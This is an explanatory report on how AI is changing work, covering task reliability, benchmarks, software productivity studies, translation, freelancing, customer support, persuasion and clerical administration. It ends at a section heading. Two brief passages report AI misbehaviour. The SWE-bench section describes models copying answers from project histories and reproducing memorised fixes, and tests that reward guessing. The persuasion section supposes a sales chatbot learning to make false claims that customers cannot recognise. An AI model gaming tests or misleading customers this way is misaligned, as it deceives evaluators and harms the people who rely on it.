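A system that succeeds at 95% of individual steps will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), if every step must succeed and the chances are independent. At 99% per step, it will complete the task about 82% of the time. A small improvement in reliability on short tasks can therefore make a large difference on long ones.

The calculation changes if the system can notice and repair its errors. Let r be the chance that a step succeeds, q the share of errors that the system repairs, and n the number of steps. The chance of completing the task is

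P = (1 − (1 − r)(1 − q))ⁿ.

If a system gets 95% of steps right on a 20-step task, repairing half of its errors raises its chance of success from 36% to 60%. Repairing four in five raises it to 82%, the same as for a system that gets 99% of steps right without repairs. Some errors cannot be repaired, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, the AI systems devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors. They also forgot stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. Simple prompting can help with checking. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its documents as images before submitting them, it did so in 97% of cases, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

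The same reasoning explains why a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. With independent steps and 95% reliability, a system has at least an even chance of completing 13 steps, but an 80% chance of completing only four. METR's method allows the decline to be steeper or gentler, with a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours and the 95% horizon is about 25 minutes. An employer who cannot check the results, and so needs a high success rate, can hand over only much shorter tasks.

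The steps in real tasks are not independent. If a system had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them about once in ten million attempts, yet Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, for instance because one misread instruction spoils everything that follows. Such clustering can let a system complete many more long tasks than the simple formula predicts.

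The effect of task length varies between tests. In GDPval, models do best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that took people under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any that took more than 163 minutes. On the freelance projects, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human time rose. Models still cannot transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours.

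OpenAI's records of its own research staff show both patterns. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report from November, gives the agents' success rate as 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success varied more by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring model training, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so better models may not explain all of the rise since March.

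Task length thus seems to be a fair guide to difficulty within one kind of work but a poor one across kinds. We can infer little from a model's 16-hour horizon in software about how long a task it could complete in architecture.

### Whether the tests give the same order

| Test | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Digital tasks in government, retail and wholesale trade; tasks under two hours | Longer tasks; briefs that leave out context |
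| Remote Labor Index | Audio editing, logos and advertisements, reports, data collection, interactive charts | Architecture, game development, web development |
| METR's comparison across domains | Software, science questions, mathematics contests | Operating a computer through its screen |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Shorter tasks | Tasks with unstated information, many items to track, conflicting records or changes midway |

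Across the tests, AI does well when it has a clear brief and all the material, and can produce the result as text or code. It does worse when it has to find out what the task requires, or judge how something looks and behaves in use. This roughly matches the forecast based on how easily results can be checked, since a model cannot easily check whether a building's plans match the client's sketch.

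These tests do not rank occupations in the same order. AI does best at software in METR's comparison, but web development was among its weaker areas in Mazeika and colleagues' test of freelance work, partly because clients also judge how the finished site looks. That test excluded back-end development, the part of programming that users never see, because its evaluators could not easily assess it, so it may underrate AI's ability to replace programmers. Interactive charts, which also require code, were among AI's early successes.

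Results in creative work were just as mixed. Models matched professionals at making sound effects for a game and separating a singer's voice from the music, but mostly failed at making games and architectural designs. GDPval includes only work that an employee could do on a computer, so its strong results in retail don't mean AI can run a shop.

An occupation's place in the order therefore depends on which of its tasks a test includes. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers work that depends on talking with clients, so they provide no evidence about live customer service, which ranks near the top of Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. The order can also change quickly, as it did for short computer-use tasks between 2025 and 2026.

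### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines will be able to do particular tasks and occupations (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

In their combined 2016 forecasts, the researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027 and retail work by 2031. They expected it to outperform people at writing a bestselling book by 2049, at surgery by 2053 and at AI research later still.

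Language was among the first kinds of work to change, and chatbots were writing decent school essays about three years ahead of the forecast. The dates for truck driving and retail work have not yet passed. The forecast for AI research now looks the least accurate. OpenAI's agents already complete over a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, decades before the researchers expected machines to take over the occupation. Completing these tasks does not amount to replacing human researchers, and most of the OpenAI specialists quoted in the November report still credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

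*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. AI will probably be able to do the fine-tuning task well before 2028, given how often OpenAI's agents already succeed at supervising training. The freelance tests are less informative about the website and the song, because web development was a weak area in 2025 and editing audio is easier than composing a convincing song.

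The respondents' longer forecasts are hard to reconcile. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Yet a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year difference suggests that researchers think of a job as something other than a list of tasks, or that the wording of the question strongly affects their answers. In the year since the 2022 survey, the forecast date had moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

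## Software

Forecasters usually name software development as the first skilled occupation that AI will transform. There is plenty of code to train on, computers can test it, and firms could try the tools without reorganizing work. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, launched in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and completed code as programmers typed in their editors. Later tools, called agents, edit whole files alongside a developer. Developers can give the most independent agents a task and get back a finished change.

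Studies of these tools count standard units of work. Developers keep each project in a repository, an archive of its code and history, and save a batch of related changes as a commit. They open a pull request to have colleagues review a change and merge it into the main version. A release is a packaged version for users.

### What AI does at each stage

Dubach (2026) estimates in a blog post that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of the work on a piece of software over its life. If the share is 30%, AI that doubles the speed of writing code would cut the total time by 15%, and AI that writes it instantly would cut the total by 30%.

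Agents now do some of the rest. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) says they make a first attempt at every stage from planning to fixing faults in running systems, while people keep control of the architecture, the product's purpose and the final judgement of quality. In late 2026, firms that rely heavily on agents divide the work roughly as follows:

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
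|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Drafts plans, builds quick prototypes | Choose the purpose and the priorities |
| Design | Proposes structures | Settle the architecture, split the work into pieces an agent can handle |
| Writing | Writes most new code | State what they need, correct the agent |
| Testing | Writes and runs routine tests | Decide what counts as correct |
| Review | Comments on most changes, approves some | Judge the risky changes, answer for the result |
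| Deployment | Helps to configure systems and sort faults | Connect large systems, decide when to release |
| Maintenance | Updates documentation and outside components, fixes bugs | Deal with old code whose reasons nobody wrote down |

Developers readily hand chores to AI agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests most often concern documentation, testing and the outside components a program relies on. Harder tasks need someone who knows the subject. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes how a physicist supervising a coding agent caught a physically invalid calculation that had passed every numerical test. It also cites a benchmark on which agents still struggle to connect the many components of a large company's systems.

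### More changes per developer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set staff a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the target, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By the end of the study they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The number of merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

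AI did not cause all of this. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. In simplified form, their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + a + b × log(1 + AI-written lines so far),

where a is the jump when a developer starts using AI and b is the further gain from accumulated use. At the level of use in April 2026, the AI terms come to 0.11 + 0.025 × 11, or about 0.38. Since e^0.38 is 1.46, AI raised output by about 46%. The accumulated part is less certain, because productive developers also pile up AI-written lines faster. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give about 14% and 18%, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate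 an effect that grows with use. They also call their results an upper bound for the industry, since this company put no limit on spending and had many new projects.

By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, its main coding agent. If AI increased pull requests by 46%, each developer would have opened about 30 a month without it, so the 14 extra ones cost about $61 each. Developers had previously opened roughly one per working day, so the AI's charges are small compared with a day's pay, and review costs more than the AI does.

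AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the latter gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The records do not show whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones introduced by AI.

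Microsoft introduced command-line coding agents in early 2026 to engineers who already had Copilot in their editors. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study, whereas an earlier gain from Cursor, an AI code editor, had disappeared from open-source projects by the third month. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, and they found a larger gain from Microsoft's own product than from Claude Code.

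*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, through to releases. It matches each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Independent agents | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
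| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a new tool just as a busy project begins, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits settled 23% higher after people adopted Docker, compared with 109% for AI agents that work alongside developers. Even if the whole Docker effect were due to bias, correcting for it would leave most of the AI increase in commits. The same correction could eliminate a 20% increase in releases, although the non-AI tools used for comparison had much smaller effects than AI at every stage.

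### Trials of developers' speed

Randomised trials establish cause and effect better than field studies, but they have not kept up with new AI tools. In an early experiment, developers with an AI assistant finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster. *From Determinism to Delegation* reports that in later trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, AI users completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most.

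METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the developers had expected it to make them more than 20% faster.

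In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, but both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR could not measure exactly how long each task took. METR considers the data very weak evidence on the size of any speed-up and is redesigning the study.

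Later agents do not help everywhere. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* reports a comparison in industrial robotics in which developers finished 3 of 12 attempts with an agent on the first day and 9 of 12 without one. The sample is too small to estimate an average effect, but agents could plausibly do badly on specialised industrial code.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. Faster coding encourages people to do things they would once have skipped, such as building an interactive chart that hardly matters to the project. METR staff, who knew how badly participants in the 2025 trial had judged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

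### Shares of AI-written code

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google reports AI's share of new code, which may differ from its share of merged code. Both figures are self-reported. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were eventually labelled as AI-authored, but the researchers could not see how staff applied the label.

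Outside estimates are lower than the companies' figures. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-generated code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Demirer and colleagues found Claude Code's signature on more than 5% of public commits by early 2026. That count misses code from other tools and AI-written code that developers submit under their own names. The outside estimates also cover different dates, units and groups of developers from the companies' figures, so they do not contradict them.

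Single achievements are even harder to generalise from. Porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust reportedly took 11 days, but this too is the developers' own account. Porting also suits AI unusually well, because the existing program already defines what the new one must do.

### From code to products

In Demirer and colleagues' data, AI multiplied lines of code by 17 and releases by only 1.3. They explain the difference with a model in which the output of each stage is an input to the next, alongside human effort. Their best estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, so people can't easily make up for a lack of review with more code. With starting levels set to 1, this gives

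Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort at this stage and Y is this stage's output. If H stays at 1, Y can never exceed 1.59, however large X becomes.

Releases come five steps after lines of code. Applying the formula five times turns the 228% increase in code from autocomplete into an increase of about 9% in releases, close to the 10% in the data. An unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. If the model is right, autocomplete had already produced almost all the gain in releases that faster coding alone could bring, and agents achieved more because they also took over some of the later work. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. They fitted it to the results for one kind of tool and assumed that every stage works the same way.

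The bottleneck is visible in code review. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The company thus reduced the effort of checking each change partly by having people review a smaller share of them. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but slow damage such as tangled code might not show up this way. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the success rate of builds, the automated runs that assemble and test software, has fallen to a five-year low of 70.8%.

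More products do not guarantee more use either. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on the Apple, Android or Chrome stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users, possibly because the apps are poor or users' attention is limited.

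The rising share does not mean that fewer apps find an audience. If 21% of 50,000 apps once passed ten ratings, that would be 10,500 apps, the same number as 14% of 75,000. Monthly releases have since grown beyond 75,000. App-store download figures also leave out useful software that companies write for themselves, such as a scheduling tool that a firm builds instead of buying.

### When the tests are wrong

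Software should be one of the easiest fields in which to measure AI, because a program can check code automatically. The best-known test, SWE-bench, gives a model a real project's code and a description of a problem, and the model must change the code to fix it. Automated tests then decide whether the fix works, but some of these tests turned out to be faulty.

OpenAI helped to popularise SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for quality. It withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026. All the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original human fixes, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16%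 of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A capable model might fail such tests by taking a different but valid approach, while a model that remembered the original fix would pass.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some task descriptions were vague or misleading and some of the tests used to check solutions were too strict. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

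The scores could therefore understate or overstate ability. Faulty tests can also distort a model's training, for instance by rewarding it for guessing the function name a test requires.

### Programmers and developers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers, who mainly write and test code, separately from software developers, who also design systems. It projects that from 2024 to 2034 employment will fall 6% for programmers and grow 15% for developers and software testers combined. The number of programmers, by far the smaller group, had been shrinking for two decades before coding assistants appeared, while the number of developers grew, so AI cannot fully explain the difference. Still, the projections fit the division of labour between AI and people, because programmers' work mostly consists of the stages that agents do best. Programmers also rank highest on Anthropic's measure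 of observed exposure.

Less experienced developers gained most in the large trials, yet employment has fallen among young workers across occupations exposed to AI. Both can be true because a tool that helps beginners write acceptable code also lets senior developers do without them. Some senior engineers in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey said they now have an agent work on code while they review designs or attend meetings, and one doubted that juniors could use agents as effectively.

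Employment also depends on whether demand for software grows as fast as each developer's output. There is little sign of such growth in consumer apps, and demand inside companies is largely unmeasured. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one person working as a one-person team on an existing, regulated system, directing several AI agents. Working this way could mean fewer developers per project or more projects worth starting, and a single case cannot show which effect is larger.

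### Forerunner or exception

Software may be a poor guide to other kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues call it by far the most advanced application of generative AI, and warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. Developers can test a change before anyone uses it and often reverse it afterwards, whereas a solicitor cannot take back advice a client has acted on. The company in He and colleagues' study could reduce human review partly because it had these protections. A hospital that reduced review of treatment plans would run a much greater risk.

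The imbalance between drafting and checking is more likely to recur in other fields, because many kinds of office work end with someone approving a document, and AI can produce documents faster than firms can train people to judge them. But agents now prepare and review whole pull requests as well as write code, so a bottleneck at one stage may not last.

The small gain in older repositories may be a better indication of what to expect in other office work than the average gain. A ten-year-old program often contains odd rules added for a particular customer or to work around a fault. An insurer's claims procedures or a council's planning files contain similar exceptions, often with even less explanation. An agent that follows only the written instructions can break these rules without detecting the error.

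## Language work and office administration

Translators and invoice clerks both work mainly with text, and both rank high on exposure to AI. A translator's product is the text itself, so a customer can use a machine's version immediately. A clerk handles text in order to change something else, such as a payment, a booking or someone's entitlement to a benefit, so a machine that replaces the clerk needs access to the organisation's records and permission to alter them. Software took over many of the simplest clerical steps decades ago, while translators faced little competition from machines until free machine translation became good enough to use.

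### Translation

Google Translate provides the longest record of a language profession competing with a free machine. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released the service as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. Since people might have used it more in places where translators were already losing work, the researchers also used an instrumental variable, which affects use of the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs, and found the same result. In a summary for the non-profit foundation Convoco, they estimate that American translators would have gained about 28,000 more jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

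At first, machine translation only slowed the profession's growth. But the number of translators in the United States has fallen markedly in the last five years, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Their share of employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is now below average.

Prices were also slow to fall. An early study of online freelancers, summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found that Google Translate reduced translators' earnings without much change in what they charged. More recent reports describe falling rates. In Estonia, translators earned about €12 a page in 2019, and some bids for contracts are now below €8 a page, according to Press.lv's *ИИ уже забрал часть работы*. *AI’s Improved Accuracy Squeezes Translation Industry in Japan* reports that the combined sales of 100 Japanese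 translation companies fell by 9.7% between fiscal 2022 and 2025, while their profits fell by 70.7%. Their combined profit margin fell from 7% to about 2%, although a third of the companies increased their sales.

Much of the remaining work is correcting machine output. A translator in Wales told the Cambrian News (*The human touch*) that this pays far less than translating, although fixing a bad draft can take longer than starting again. If an agency pays a fixed, lower rate per page, any extra time is unpaid work for the translator, so the machine can be cheaper for the agency even when it saves no human time.

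AI translations can need a lot of correction. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* describes a study by an organisation that uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles. The study covered 119 articles in ten language pairs. The work took 1,068 hours, about nine hours an article, and editors changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three-quarters of the corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Such errors are hard to find because the text around them reads well. One medical translator found a draft in which the symbol for "micro" had become "milli", which would make a dose a thousand times too large.

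Large institutions with demanding texts differ in how many translators they have chosen to keep. The European Commission still has 55 people working on Estonian translations, Press.lv reports. The head of the International Monetary Fund has said that technology reduced the number of its translators and interpreters from 200 to 50, according to HK01's *翻譯員遭AI搶飯碗收入暴跌70% 業者揭潤飾文稿真相*.

### Freelance writing

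Online freelance marketplaces show changes in demand early because clients hire for one job at a time. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used records from Upwork, one of the largest, to compare freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected heavily with other freelancers, before and after its release. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports from their working paper that, in a given month, the affected freelancers were 1.2% less likely to get any work and took 4.7% fewer jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that freelancers with strong records suffered too.

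Studies of client demand find larger changes. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a finding by Demirci and colleagues that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to more manual work. Both results can be right, since a freelancer who loses writing jobs can bid for other work. Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest declines in short writing and translation jobs. A client who needs one product description has little reason to find, brief and pay a freelancer if a chatbot can write an adequate one in a minute.

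The most recent figures come from staff at OpenAI and Upwork, two companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) sorted a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories and compared them with the jobs clients posted.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year (percentage points) |
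|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.27% | −0.57 |
| Professional and business writing | 10.18% | 0.41% | −0.10 |
| Customer service and technical support | 6.52% | 1.23% | +0.11 |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 0.85% | 3.80% | −0.16 |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.37% | 1.09% | −0.30 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.28% | 3.20% | −0.19 |

Content writing lost almost a third of its share of posts on Upwork in a year. Data entry lost more than a fifth, although people rarely use ChatGPT for it, so clients have presumably automated it by other means or need less of it. Customer service gained share even though people use ChatGPT heavily for it. Over a longer period, 43 of 63 categories fit the simple pattern in which work that is relatively common on ChatGPT loses share and other work gains it. These figures are shares of posts on one marketplace, so a category can gain share while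 its number of posts falls.

### Customer support

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied technical support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced agents improved the most.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Some human customer service agents received an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of a chat. The agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

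Weaker agents benefited most, as in the earlier study. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. These agents used the assistant less than others did, so over-reliance is an unlikely cause. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once. When the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted routines that already worked well.

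Both studies kept a person in every conversation, so neither tested whether AI could replace human agents. On Taobao, a chatbot already responds to each customer first and transfers the cases it cannot resolve. The number of human agents the company needs depends heavily on how many cases the chatbot transfers, which the trial did not vary.

Some companies have replaced support staff with AI and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant for routine enquiries. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 redundancies in August 2025, a few weeks after attributing them to a new voice bot, and admitted that it still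 needed the jobs. These two cases show little about how often such replacements fail, because successful ones attract less attention.

### Persuasion

Sales, fundraising and political campaigning all involve changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for success. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the humans did.

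The AI won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Coaching the debaters on their own transcripts and letting them practise against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage may be smaller in speech, because 294 words take about two minutes to say and few people on a doorstep would listen that long without interrupting.

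In the fundraising experiment, 18 professional canvassers competed with the AI to win donations to Save the Children. Survey participants could each donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. However, the canvassers had to persuade people by typing, and they usually talk to people in person.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The loss of effect matters less to a charity that has already received a donation than to a campaign that needs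 votes next year.

A business using such a chatbot would also have to check what the chatbot told customers. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A chatbot rewarded only for sales could therefore learn to make claims that customers would not recognize as false.

### One invoice, from arrival to payment

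Reading and writing text is usually the easy part of administration. Suppose a furniture supplier emails a company an invoice for 40 chairs at £120 each. The warehouse recorded only 38 chairs, so the invoice is £240 too high.

| Step | What older software does | What a language model adds | What needs access, a decision or a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Accepts invoices sent as structured data | Recognises an invoice among ordinary emails | Access to the mailbox |
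| Reading | Reads familiar layouts | Reads almost any layout, including notes in the email | Nothing, if the scan is clear |
| Checking the supplier | Looks up the supplier and catches repeated invoice numbers | Notices a suspicious message | Someone must confirm new bank details |
| Matching | Compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record | Recognises that "task chair" and "office seating" are the same item | Access to both records |
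| Resolving the difference | Flags the £240 and stops | Finds the delivery note and drafts a query to the supplier | Someone decides whether to pay for 38 chairs or wait |
| Assigning the cost | Reuses the code from the last purchase | Suggests a code for an unusual one | Someone decides what to do if the budget is spent |
| Approval | Sends the invoice to the right manager | Summarises the problem | A manager with authority over the budget signs |
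| Payment | Schedules the transfer and updates the accounts | Very little | A second person releases the money |

A language model helps most with invoices that have unfamiliar layouts or discrepancies such as missing goods. In companies that could afford it, software has long compared the numbers. If such a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, its software might pass 800 without help. A clerk who spends 15 minutes on each of the other 200 would need 50 hours. A model that collects the documents and drafts the queries might cut this to six minutes each, or 20 hours, but it would save no time on the first 800. A company whose staff still type in every invoice has much more to gain.

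An insurance claim goes through similar steps, but the exceptions are harder to handle. After a kitchen flood, a model can read the plumber's report, sort the photographs and find the relevant clause in the policy. The insurer must still decide whether the pipe burst or had been leaking for months, because the policy may cover only a burst. If the insurer refuses to pay, the customer can ask why and take the dispute further.

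### What finance chiefs expect

American chief financial officers and other senior finance executives expect AI to reduce clerical work, though slowly, according to a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The research team includes John Graham of Duke University, who has run such surveys for 30 years. The March working paper describes 603 responses from November and December 2025 and 145 from the following weeks. The May revision uses 734.

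After weighting the answers to match the economy, the researchers estimate that AI will reduce employment by a little under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs. The margin of error runs from 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. About three-quarters of the reduction is in finance and high-skill services. Companies with at least 500 employees expect AI to reduce their workforces by 0.7%, while smaller ones expect slight growth.

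The executives also expect routine clerical workers' share of their staff to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly in large companies. They were answering a separate question, so this does not show that most of the 502,000 jobs are clerical. But when asked which roles AI would replace or enhance, they mentioned replacement more often than enhancement for only one large group, office and administrative support, by about two to one. For legal work, they mentioned enhancement about twice as often as replacement. Half of the companies said AI would replace no roles.

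The numbers are small partly because most companies have barely started. Median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $258 per employee at large companies and $357 at small ones, mostly for subscriptions and other running costs. That is enough to give staff a chatbot, but not to rebuild an accounts department. In a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 90% of firms reported that AI had no measurable effect on employment over the previous three years, according to People Matters.

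Executives have forecast their own companies' sales fairly accurately, but they have little experience predicting the effects of AI. Graham also pointed out in Mint that the survey covers only established companies, and new companies often create the jobs that follow a new technology. His co-author Salomé Baslandze warned that many of the clerical jobs at risk are "stepping stones" into the middle class.

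### Public offices

The finance survey leaves out government, which employs many people to process applications, benefits and permits. Evidence on AI in government mostly concerns AI office assistants. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, and users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated a separate trial of its own and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Saving time on emails may not speed up a permit if the delay comes from waiting for another department's opinion.

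In language work, public bodies behave more like other employers. The Cambrian News reports that a rural Welsh council has asked its seven translators to start using AI tools to work faster.

The law treats decisions about citizens differently from drafts. In Germany, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A computer can therefore calculate a tax bill from fixed rules, but a planning officer must still weigh a neighbour's objection. Public bodies must also often give reasons for a refusal. A language model can write a convincing letter for either outcome, so the letter doesn't prove that the authority decided on the grounds stated in it. The official who signs it has to check the file, which takes much longer than reading the draft.

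Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automated decisions without that check. From the mid-2010s the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits only in the other half, seemed to have earned A$500 a fortnight throughout. The system could demand money back from a person who had reported everything correctly. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but a language model that misread a rule could repeat its error across just as many cases.

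### Old systems and agents that can use them

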